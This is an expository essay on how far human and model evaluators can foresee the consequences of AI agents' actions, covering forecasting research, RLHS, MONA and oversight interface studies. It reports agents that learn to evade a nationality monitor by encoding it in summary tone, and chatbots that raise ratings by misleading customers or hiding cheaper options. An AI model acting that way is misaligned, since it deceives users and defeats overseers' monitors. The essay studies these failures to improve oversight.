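All of those forecasts came from computer models backed by decades of observations. There is much less evidence on how well people forecast over long periods. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasts of ten years or more, it found that most were too vague to score or didn't state probabilities.

The main exception is a small study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

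Thirteen people took part in 1988, including 4 experts on nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries). The 34 participants in 1997 included 11 proliferation experts and 9 experts on borders. People counted as experts if they said they had worked or published on the subject. Participants spent only about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving events to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

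Both groups did worse at greater distances, but error grew 2.5 times faster for borders than for proliferation. Expertise helped only on proliferation. With *t* as the number of years ahead, and E equal to 1 for an expert and 0 for anyone else, the fitted Brier scores were:

Proliferation: 0.03 + 0.002*t* − 0.02E

Borders: 0.03 + 0.005*t*

(The border formula leaves out expertise because its effect was too small to distinguish from zero.) Suppose a decision can tolerate a Brier score of 0.06. Setting each formula equal to 0.06 and solving for *t* gives the horizons:

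| Domain and evaluator | Calculation | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, non-experts | (0.06 − 0.03) / 0.002 | 15 years |
| Proliferation, experts | (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.002 | 25 years |
| Borders, everyone | (0.06 − 0.03) / 0.005 | 6 years |

One threshold gives three horizons, the longest about four times the shortest, as supporters of a horizon profile would expect.

These figures are less certain than they look, though. Distance and expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores, so a forecast on a particular country could be far better or worse than the line implies. The published coefficients are also rounded, so error on proliferation could have grown by anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025 a year, which would put the non-experts' horizon between 20 and 12 years. The whole proliferation result also depends on three countries, since only India, Pakistan and North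 Korea became declared nuclear powers.

A more serious problem is that the two domains were not equally difficult. As the review for Open Philanthropy warns, comparing raw scores across subjects can mislead, because a forecaster may simply have had easier questions. Rare events make low Brier scores easy to get. At 25 years, someone who gave every case the average rate of change would have scored 0.10 on proliferation and 0.17 on borders. With the average rate for each period as the baseline, the forecasters' skill is roughly:

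| Skill | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, experts | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Proliferation, non-experts | −0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Borders, everyone | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

If the threshold is a skill of 0.3, non-experts on proliferation fall below it at about 14 years, as do both groups on borders. Non-experts therefore no longer show a gap between the domains, but experts on proliferation are still above the threshold at 25 years. Both groups are below it at five years on proliferation, but those figures deserve little weight because only one of the 42 cases changed within five years, and rounding alone could change the skill substantially. The baseline is also hard to beat, because it uses rates of change that nobody could have known beforehand.

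The gap reappears under a third score, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that as the horizon lengthened from 5 to 25 years, experts' AUC on proliferation fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 and non-experts' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75. By this measure, even the non-experts' 25-year forecasts on proliferation were better than either group's 5-year forecasts on borders.

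An evaluator who approves requests has to separate the harmful ones from the rest, so sorting is a large part of the job. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, someone who acted whenever the experts' five-year probability of proliferation reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases, with false alarms on 4% of the others. AUC also doesn't improve just because events are rare. On balance, the study supports separate horizons for the two domains, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the score, so a profile that lists domains also needs to name the score.

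### Why foresight works in some domains

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied the quick, successful decisions of fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, had documented how confidently people get things wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they nevertheless agreed on two conditions for trusting a person's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for present cues to indicate what will happen, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

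Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging figures such as unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. This closely resembles the case of the agent that asks to send report.csv, where the evaluator has to notice that something is wrong with a request that looks like routine accounting.

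The regularity condition fits the difference between proliferation and borders well. A country needs particular materials, technology and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons. In a commentary on the study, the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when regularity is moderate, because non-experts can also predict very regular domains and nobody can predict very irregular ones.

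The feedback condition fits less well. Nobody making a 25-year forecast in 1997 had learned how from the results of hundreds of earlier ones. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the experts instead asked a few good questions, such as whether the country had an active weapons programme, whether it felt its survival was at risk, and whether alliances or sanctions could change its mind. This is closer to reasoning from known causes than to intuition, and it may work for forecasts that reach too far ahead for feedback to arrive in time. Tetlock and colleagues propose testing whether a checklist could turn generalists into "instant experts" in regular domains, and expect it to help less with borders.

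The two conditions give some idea of where evaluators of AI agents will struggle. Renaming files is regular, and mistakes are soon noticed. Changing who can open a folder is also fairly regular, but a leak may go unnoticed for months, so the evaluator learns little from practice (though a checklist might help). Feedback on a public announcement is quick, but the reaction may depend on who sees it first. Hiring decisions have slow feedback and an irregular environment, so an evaluator could approve them for years without getting better at judging them.

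An evaluator who refuses an action never sees what it would have done, so evaluators can learn from mistaken approvals but rarely from mistaken refusals. As a result, a person could become steadily more cautious without getting any better at seeing further ahead.

### From events to actions

Weather and borders change whether or not the forecaster does anything. An evaluator has to judge what difference an action will make, and skill at predicting events may not carry over to that task. Poast, another commentator on the Tetlock study, complained that policymakers would find it far more useful to know how new sanctions would change Iran's chances of getting nuclear weapons than to know the chances themselves.

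The difference an action makes to the risk of harm is

Effect = P(harm if approved) − P(harm if refused)

Suppose an evaluator estimates the probability of an outcome with and without an action, and each estimate is typically off by 0.1. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If approving an action raises the risk of a data breach from 2% to 5%, the true effect is 0.03, much smaller than that error. An evaluator who misjudges both probabilities in the same way estimates the difference more accurately, because the shared error cancels out. Still, someone can be good at predicting whether a project will succeed and have little idea whether the next action helps.

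Experiments with people show that this ability is uneven. DellaVigna and Pope, in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort at a simple typing task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts had smaller errors than non-experts but were no better at ordering the incentives by effectiveness. Academic rank and citations didn't predict accuracy.

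Forecasters did worse in a much larger field experiment. In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes for encouraging exercise on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Nearly half the programmes increased gym visits, but outside judges failed to predict which would work best.

Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft had tested in controlled experiments improved the measure they were designed to improve. The teams had presumably built features they expected to work, so they were wrong more often than right. Microsoft didn't test the ideas its staff had rejected, so the figure can't show whether those would have been worse. For AI research ideas, the majority votes of experts were no better than a coin toss.

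These results strengthen the case against a single horizon in clock time. Judges couldn't pick the best gym programme over four weeks, yet proliferation experts could sort countries 25 years ahead. But the tasks weren't equally hard, because the gym programmes, like the research ideas, were all sensible attempts at a goal. The gym study is a good reason to measure whether people can foresee the effects of particular actions before assuming that they can, though it doesn't show that people lack this ability.

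Companies that use agents could measure foresight horizons more easily than most researchers can. They could copy a task into a test environment, let the agent continue with and without a particular action, and compare the results with what evaluators had predicted. Repeating this for consequences at several distances would produce a skill curve for the effects of actions and show evaluators what happens after a refusal.

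### Would a few groups be enough?

A full horizon profile would require a large number of judgements. A company that distinguishes 10 domains, 5 types of action and 4 kinds of evaluator would have 200 combinations to measure. For each combination, estimating the evaluators' accuracy to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 judgements at one distance, so measuring it at 5 distances takes 500. The full profile would therefore need about 100,000 judgements, whereas Hossain and colleagues collected 960 in their whole experiment.

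Supporters of a simpler scheme can reply that most of the 50 combinations of domain and action type will turn out to be alike. If three groups of actions could replace them, the company would need only 6,000 judgements. The groups might reflect how regular the consequences are and how quickly evaluators learn of them. In weather forecasting, the horizon varies predictably with at least one feature, the averaging period. It lengthens almost in a straight line as the period grows, so someone who knew the horizon for two-day and eight-day averages could make a good guess at the horizon for four-day averages.

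Other features are harder to group by. In the weather table, the tropics have the longest horizon of the three regions for lower-level wind, but for upper-level temperature their horizon is more than a week shorter than the northern hemisphere's. Whether a region counts as predictable therefore depends on what is being forecast. In the Tetlock study, it can also matter who is forecasting, because a group for proliferation would need separate figures for experts and non-experts, while a group for borders would not.

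To find out whether groups are enough for AI agents, researchers would have to assign types of action to groups before measuring anything, since it is easy to find groups afterwards that fit by luck. They would then measure the horizon for several types in each group and calculate how much of the variation lies between groups:

ρ = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the groups' averages and σ²_within is the variance among types in the same group. It makes sense to use the logarithms of the horizons, because a designer cares more about whether a figure is off by a factor of two than whether it is off by two steps. If file operations had horizons of 18, 20 and 22 steps and negotiations had horizons of 2, 2 and 3, ρ would be close to 1 and each group's average would be a good estimate for the types in it. If file operations ranged from 3 steps to 60, their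 average would be useless for estimating the horizon of a particular type, however much it differed from the average for negotiations.

A high ρ would not be enough evidence on its own, because overestimating a horizon is more dangerous than underestimating it. Researchers should also leave out one type of action at a time, predict its horizon from the rest of its group, and count how often the prediction is too long by more than a designer could accept. If that happened rarely, and separate measurements for every type did hardly any better, a few groups would be enough. If it happened often, the company would have to pay for the longer profile or give the agent less freedom.

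There is a compromise between using a group's figure and measuring every type from scratch, which statisticians call partial pooling. The estimate for one type of action is a weighted average:

Estimate = *w* × (its own measured horizon) + (1 − *w*) × (its group's average)

The weight *w* is small when there are few judgements about a type of action and approaches 1 as they accumulate. If a new type has a measured horizon of 12 steps, its group averages 6 and *w* is 0.25, the estimate is 7.5 steps. This makes good use of scarce data when the members of a group are alike. But the estimate for a rare type stays close to the group's average, and a rare type may well be the one that least resembles the rest of its group.

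## The view that information matters more than distance

People who hold the third view think a horizon profile sorts judgements by the wrong features. They argue that accuracy depends mostly on what the evaluator sees, what question the evaluator answers and who supplies the information. On this view, a horizon describes a whole review procedure, so the same person could have a long horizon under one procedure and a short one under another.

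The best evidence from people comes from the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, who gave each reviewer one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
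| The same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organizing them better may have had no effect, because the 95% interval for that step runs from a 19.7-point fall in unsafe approvals to a 3.8-point rise.

Information made a large difference in this experiment, but the length of the workflow made almost none. With the full log, reviewers approved 33% of the unsafe requests in 12-step workflows and 32% of those in shorter ones. With the best screen, they approved 22% and 27%. However, each group contains only 60 decisions, and a request with a long history doesn't necessarily have distant consequences.

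The view comes in a moderate version and a strong one. Suppose that skill falls in a straight line with distance *d*, and that some extra information raises it by a fixed amount *c*:

Skill = *a* + *cI* − *bd*

Here *a* is the skill at distance zero without the information, *b* is the skill lost with each step, and *I* is 1 if the evaluator has the information and 0 otherwise. At a threshold *q*, the horizon is (*a* + *cI* − *q*)/*b*. If *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.05, *c* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5, the horizon is 6 steps without the information and 10 with it. In this moderate version of the view, horizons exist but are properties of procedures. In the strong version, *b* is close to zero once the evaluator has the right information, so there is no horizon worth measuring. Hossain and colleagues varied the information (*I*) but not the distance (*d*), so their results fit either version.

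### When the agent shapes the prediction

Evaluators often get their information from the agent they are evaluating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this undermines reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The raters usually make a foresight judgement, rating an answer before seeing its consequences. Liang and colleagues propose asking for a hindsight judgement instead, after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences.

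They define the two values like this, in slightly simplified notation:

Foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

E means the expected value, *s* is the state of the world when the conversation ends, and *z* is the person's state of mind at that moment. U(s, z) is the total benefit the person can expect from then on, given how they will behave. In the foresight value, *s* comes from the person's own beliefs, *b*, while in the hindsight value it comes from a separate model of the world with internal state *w*.

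The agent's output affects *z*, and therefore *b*. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot might claim that the cheapest one has it. Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if it fails the requirement. If it meets the requirement, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who believes the chatbot expects a score of 1. If only one in five such televisions really had 8K resolution, the expected score would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1), or −0.6. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating either by recommending a better television or by making a bad one sound better, and the second is often easier.

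This kind of persuasion can't affect a world model that never receives the conversation as input. Its predictions about televisions may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make them worse by exaggerating. The chatbot's output can still affect the hindsight value by changing what the customer buys, which is how good advice should affect it.

The customer's mistake in this example is about the present. They understand what happens after someone buys a television, but they are wrong about which television they are buying. The theory in *RLHS* assumes that all errors are of this kind, because the person and the AI share the same model of how the world changes and differ only in their beliefs about its current state. This assumption suits the third view, but it leaves out the errors that would make skill fall with distance.

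### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer chose among three options with eight features and a price. The chatbot could see all the details, but the customer had to ask for them. A larger language model played the customers during training and produced the feedback. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

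During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. With one common training algorithm, the shopping chatbot finished with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average utility was −0.71. Buying nothing scores zero, so on average the customers would have been better off buying nothing. When the simulated customers learned whether their purchase met their requirement before rating the chatbot, the trained chatbot's average rating was 0.41 and average utility was +0.18. Satisfaction and utility also diverged for the restaurant and course chatbots under immediate ratings, and hindsight again improved utility.

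The simulation didn't need to be especially good. When the chatbot's own, smaller model simulated the outcomes, utility was still +0.12.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, which differed only in the feedback used to train them. Participants rated the service twice, before and after buyers learned whether their item met the requirement:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
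|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. The consequence was only one purchase away, so bad information led to inaccurate ratings even over a short distance. The buyers made their second rating after they knew the outcome, so it wasn't a prediction. The study therefore shows that hindsight produces better ratings and better-trained chatbots, but not that anyone's foresight improved.

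Hindsight also helps only with what it reveals. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with hindsight presented a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had them. The simulation covered only the purchased item, so the customer was satisfied. The scoring rule values this purchase at 770/950, or about 0.81, so the harm was small. An agent that learned to hide better alternatives in a more serious setting could do much more harm.

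### Judging an action before and after the ending

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks longer than a shopping conversation. The tasks were set in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent might have to heat a mug and then put it in a cabinet. They used six AI models, first to choose actions and then to judge actions in recorded attempts. Because all the judges were models, the results are only suggestive about human evaluators.

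The models tended to skip necessary early steps when they could do an easier part of the task immediately. If a model was holding an unheated mug beside the table, it tended to put the mug down instead of heating it. JEV, the main model in the study, gave the necessary step (heating, cleaning or cooling the object, depending on the task) a probability of only 14.6%. When the stated goal no longer included placing the object, that probability rose to 77.6%. JEV could evidently identify the right first step, but the way the researchers posed the task hid this ability.

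Liu and colleagues then asked the models whether such steps had helped in attempts that eventually succeeded. JEV scored the steps 0.41 out of 1 on average when given the attempt only up to the action, and 0.59 when given the whole attempt. The other five models showed the same pattern.

One attempt shows in detail how the scores changed as JEV saw more. The agent put an unheated mug in a cabinet, took it out, heated it and put it back:

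| What JEV saw | Putting the unheated mug away | Going to the microwave | Opening the microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the action | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The action's immediate result as well | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| A quarter of the remaining steps | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Half of the remaining steps | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| The whole attempt | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Seeing one step further made JEV's judgement worse, because the mug was now in the cabinet and the task looked nearly done. Even when given the whole attempt, JEV scored putting the mug away too early above taking it to the microwave. If people behave similarly, showing an evaluator just the next screen could make them more confident in a mistake.

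A judge that sees a success might give every action a higher score, so Liu and colleagues also compared actions that completed part of a task with actions that changed nothing. With the whole attempt visible, JEV scored the useful actions 0.36 higher than the useless ones when asked whether the action had helped, but only 0.05 higher when asked whether the task would succeed after the action. The second question has the same answer for every action in an attempt, so it can't separate useful actions from useless ones.

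The wording also affected training. The researchers used JEV's scores to train a small language model and measured how many tasks it then completed:

| Training signal | ALFWorld | Online shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Foresight, "will the task succeed?" | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Foresight, "did this action help?" | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Hindsight, "will the task succeed?" | 69.3% | 68.3% |
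| Hindsight, "did this action help?" | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Hindsight with the right question worked best in both environments. But in ALFWorld, hindsight with the wrong question did worse than either kind of foresight or the final result alone. Foresight also did better than one might expect from the third view. Foresight with the better question achieved about 60% of the best method's gain over the final result alone in ALFWorld, and about 75% in the shopping tasks.

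An evaluator still lacks hindsight when approving an action. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who filters actions while an agent works can see only the steps so far, and they consider their models better suited to scoring actions afterwards. The longest attempts they studied had 30 actions, so their results don't show what happens when consequences are hundreds of steps away.

### People miss errors in finished work too

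If distance were the main problem, people should do well once the agent has finished and there is nothing left to predict. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who reviewed the finished work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and leaves a record of its steps and screenshots.

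In the first study, people asked the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The second study compared three kinds of summary. People spotted wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

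The researchers built the best features into a new interface and tested it against the original. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. People who correctly found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. But people who missed an error were more confident in their wrong answer with the new interface, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, and the interval for the time saved includes zero.

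This supports the third view's claim that distance isn't the only obstacle, since people made mistakes with no distance at all. It is also evidence that a better display won't be enough. One possible reason is that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the interface showed it as complete. Hossain and colleagues instead took their facts from monitoring software that never reads the agent's account of its actions. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that this explains the results, but an experiment could test it by giving reviewers the same screen with facts from either source.

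Independent software also misses some violations. The monitor in the approval experiment detected 95% of the violations visible in a single action and 86% of those that depended on earlier ones. When the researchers hid some of the agent's activity from it, the second figure fell to 64%. A reviewer who relies on such a monitor will probably miss the same violations.

### Simulating the future before approving it

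An evaluator can't have real hindsight before approving an action, but a simulation might approximate it. In *From Control to Foresight*, He and Lim (2026) propose that agents show users several possible futures before each important decision. In their example, an agent suggests a flight with a one-hour layover. The user sees a simulated 30% risk of delay, along with a later flight that avoids the risk for $50 more. He and Lim argue for the proposal but report no experiment testing it.

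Whether the simulation helps depends on its accuracy. The later flight is worth the money if a delay would cost the traveller more than about $167 at a 30% risk, or more than $1,000 at a 5% risk. He and Lim warn that language models may invent details or produce futures that are too optimistic, that several futures at once may overwhelm people, and that errors compound as a simulation extends further ahead.

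The proposal also has an incentive problem, because the agent shows the user its own exploration of possible futures. If its training rewards approval, the agent could learn to present overly optimistic futures, and the user would be misled like the customer who believes the chatbot. *RLHS* avoids this by not showing the conversation to the world model. A simulation used for approvals would probably need the same separation.

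The theory behind *RLHS* also brings distance back. Suppose the evaluator sees *N* steps of the future, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the rewards at any step can differ by at most *R*. The unseen remainder can then change a comparison between two futures by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

For example, with γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the remainder can matter by at most 9 when the evaluator sees nothing ahead, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A long enough simulation, if accurate, therefore makes the evaluator's judgement almost as good as if they had seen everything. But if the simulation gets each step right with a probability of 0.95, independently, a 20-step simulation is entirely right 36% of the time and a 50-step one only 8% of the time. Not every error matters, but the simulator still has its own horizon, and the horizon of the whole procedure can't be much longer.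 This favours the moderate version of the third view over the strong one.

*Augur* (2026) had four language models judge 50 cases, with and without a simulation of how people would react to a decision. The simulation raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on average, which the paper reports as a null result. It helped most when a model could infer little from the decision's title. The judges were again models, so it is still unknown whether people approve actions more wisely after seeing simulated futures.

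### The case for keeping outcomes out

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight in training because an agent can learn to manipulate outcomes as well as predictions. They demonstrate this with an experiment on loan applications. An agent first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

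The researchers designed the data so that cheating would earn a higher score than honesty. The decision marked as correct matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched whether their income exceeded their expenses only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an honest agent could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

An agent with ordinary training beat that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances and employment favourably, but for an English teacher with identical details, it emphasized how little money was left over and recommended checking her employment history. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the agent's score dropped sharply. An agent trained with MONA stayed near the honest limit,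 and the same change had no effect on it.

In that version, another language model approved each summary without seeing the loan decision. Farquhar and colleagues then based approval on an outcome. A frozen model, which no longer learned, read the summary and made a decision, and that decision's score became the summary's approval. The agent still optimized one step at a time, but it went back to hiding nationality in the tone. The frozen model responded to the tone even though nobody had trained it to, so the two steps of the scheme worked together again.

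This is why MONA does not base approval on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues also consider simulated outcomes less safe than the evaluator's own predictions. If the evaluator finishes the task in a simulation, the agent can nudge them into unknowingly completing a scheme. Letting the AI finish the simulated task is even less safe, since a perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning.

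The disagreement with *RLHS* is largely about whether the outcome is a trustworthy guide to what people want. A customer who learns that a television lacks 8K resolution has learned exactly what they needed to know. In the loan experiment, the score rewarded a kind of discrimination that the designers wanted to prevent, so using it as approval taught the agent to discriminate. The experiment does not directly test hindsight judgement, though, because no evaluator looked at the loan decisions before giving approval. A person who compared the decisions for Welsh and English applicants might have noticed the pattern, but they might have missed it if they saw one application at a time.

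Both sides make substantial concessions. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages, where multi-step reward hacking is most likely. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA wouldn't stop an agent from telling users what they want to hear, because this takes only one step. The shopping chatbot did something close to this. In their analysis of incentives, an agent trained with MONA still has a reason to make the evaluator expect good results. Training can even make evaluators worse at noticing errors. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because the agent won't learn good strategies that its evaluator can't understand, and they don't recommend it for current systems.

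They suggest combining MONA with methods that help evaluators judge single steps more accurately. An evaluator could then use more information about the action and its history without rewarding the agent for the outcome. It is less clear how much outcome information approval can safely include, and Heath's training runs were too short to show that limit.

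## Whether reversibility and branching change the horizon

An evaluator might sensibly let an agent edit a document but not delete a backup. Someone who believes in a single horizon can say that the evaluator sees equally far in both cases, but that the deletion requires seeing further. Supporters of a horizon profile might give reversible and irreversible actions separate horizons. Someone who puts information first would ask whether the evaluator knew which action was reversible.

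For reversibility, the first explanation is mostly right. Branching is the number of ways a task can continue after each step. In theory, it limits how far ahead a person can see, which would favour a profile over a single number, but studies of people suggest the effect is smaller than the arithmetic implies.

### How far an evaluator needs to see

Required foresight is how far ahead an evaluator would have to see to approve an action safely. If someone will notice a mistake in time to undo it, the evaluator only has to foresee what happens up to the repair. If the action can't be undone by the time someone notices, the evaluator has to foresee the consequences for as long as they matter.

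Here are three actions, with invented figures:

| Action | Mistake noticed after | Undo available for | Consequences matter for | Required foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version | 1 day | The whole project | 1 year | 1 day |
| Emailing a price offer to a customer | 3 days | 2 minutes | 90 days | 90 days |
| Deleting the only backup | 1 year, when the original fails | 30 days | 5 years | 5 years |

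An evaluator with a horizon of 14 days could safely judge the edit but should refuse the other two, or ask someone with a longer horizon. With a horizon of 100 days, the same evaluator could also judge the email. Irreversible actions don't always need long foresight, though. Nobody can unsend an email that moves lunch to one o'clock, but judging it takes little foresight because its effects are mostly over within hours.

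So a single horizon can justify different decisions about different actions. The comparison gets more complicated if the designer also sets a higher threshold for irreversible actions, because that shortens the evaluator's horizon for the same actions that require longer foresight.

It can also be hard to tell how reversible an action is. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) set out to classify the effects of actions an agent might take in a phone app. They began with three levels of reversibility: instant, possible in several steps, and impossible without outside help. The 12 specialists they consulted found this too simple. Some messaging apps let people withdraw a message for only about two minutes, an order is easier to cancel before it ships, and a reversed action may still leave notifications behind.

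One specialist accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app. She didn't notice immediately, and the change affected her learning for a long time. Changing it back would presumably have taken seconds, but the required foresight horizon was long because the mistake was so hard to notice.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models could judge the impact of actions. They used 250 recorded actions that were likely to have real effects and 1,319 from older collections, mostly harmless browsing and searching. The models did moderately well and improved when given the classification, but they tended to overestimate impact. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it could lead an agent to ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

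### What a correctable mistake costs

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert, helps show how much reversibility matters. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compared two limits on how much worse than the expert such a program can do. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε.

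If the program learns only from situations that the expert got into, a single mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. Over T steps, the chance of going wrong is at most about Tε, and going wrong can cost up to T. The extra cost can therefore be as high as

T × Tε = T²ε

The program can do better if the expert also shows it what to do in the situations it gets into itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

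uTε

With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the first limit is 10 and the second is 0.2, or fifty times smaller.

This comparison makes the second method look better than it is, because ε has a different meaning in each formula. In the first, it is the error rate in situations the expert reaches, and in the second, it is the error rate in situations the program reaches, where mistakes may be more common. The limit u also has to hold for every action in every situation the program reaches. Both formulas give upper limits on how much worse the program does than the expert, so they leave out the expert's own mistakes.

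Reversibility affects u. Ross and colleagues explain that u stays small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps. In the worst case, u is about as large as T, and the second method loses its advantage. With u = 100, both limits are 10.

The proof adds up the extra cost one step at a time, so each step can have its own value of u. If 99 steps have u = 2 and one irreversible step has u = 100, the limit is 0.001 × (198 + 100), or about 0.3, and the irreversible step accounts for about a third of it.

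The theorem is about training a program, but similar reasoning applies to approvals. Here ε would be the chance that an evaluator approves a wrong action, and u the damage that action does before someone competent corrects it. Even an evaluator who can't see far ahead will do little harm over a long task if mistakes are rare and are corrected before they do much damage.

How small u can be depends on how well people or agents recover from harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a routine update from a vendor's server, unaware that attackers have taken over the server. Every step looks safe, but the computer ends up in a network of hijacked machines. The agent could then stop the malicious program, restore the system from a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password.

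The researchers collected 1,150 comparisons of recovery plans for many kinds of such accidents. People preferred quick, narrowly targeted plans, and thoroughness counted against a plan. That preference may be sensible for a minor fault, but on a hijacked computer a quick fix could leave stolen passwords in use. People also often disagreed about which plan was better, so even whether someone has properly undone an action can be a matter of opinion. Their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means that two people would choose the same plan about 58% of the time if both plans were equally popular overall.

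Li and colleagues then trained a model on these preferences and used it to choose among an agent's recovery plans in 50 test tasks. The results scored 120 Elo points higher than the unaided agent's, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons out of three. Better recovery reduces u without anyone having to see further ahead. However, the experiment began after the harm had been detected, and in cases like the deleted backup, detection takes the most time.

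### How branching could shorten the horizon

Suppose an evaluator tries to foresee the consequences of an action by considering every way the task could continue. If the branching factor is b, there are b continuations after one step, b² after two and bᵈ after d steps. An evaluator who can consider N continuations can therefore see

d = ln N / ln b

steps ahead. Here is the horizon for two values of N:

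| Branching factor | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 steps | 20 steps |
| 10 | 4 steps | 6 steps |
| 100 | 2 steps | 3 steps |

On this reasoning, a single horizon in steps would be useless, because the same evaluator sees 13 steps ahead in one task and 2 in another. Extra effort would hardly help, since with a hundred options at each step, considering a hundred times as many continuations adds only one step.

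The calculation exaggerates the problem, because different continuations often lead to the same result. An agent can make five unrelated file edits in 120 different orders, and the files end up the same every time. If the hundred options at each step had only three meaningfully different consequences, an evaluator who could consider 10,000 continuations would see about 8 steps ahead instead of 2. The relevant branching factor therefore depends on what the evaluator is trying to foresee. An evaluator who only wants to know whether any data will leave the company can ignore most differences between continuations.

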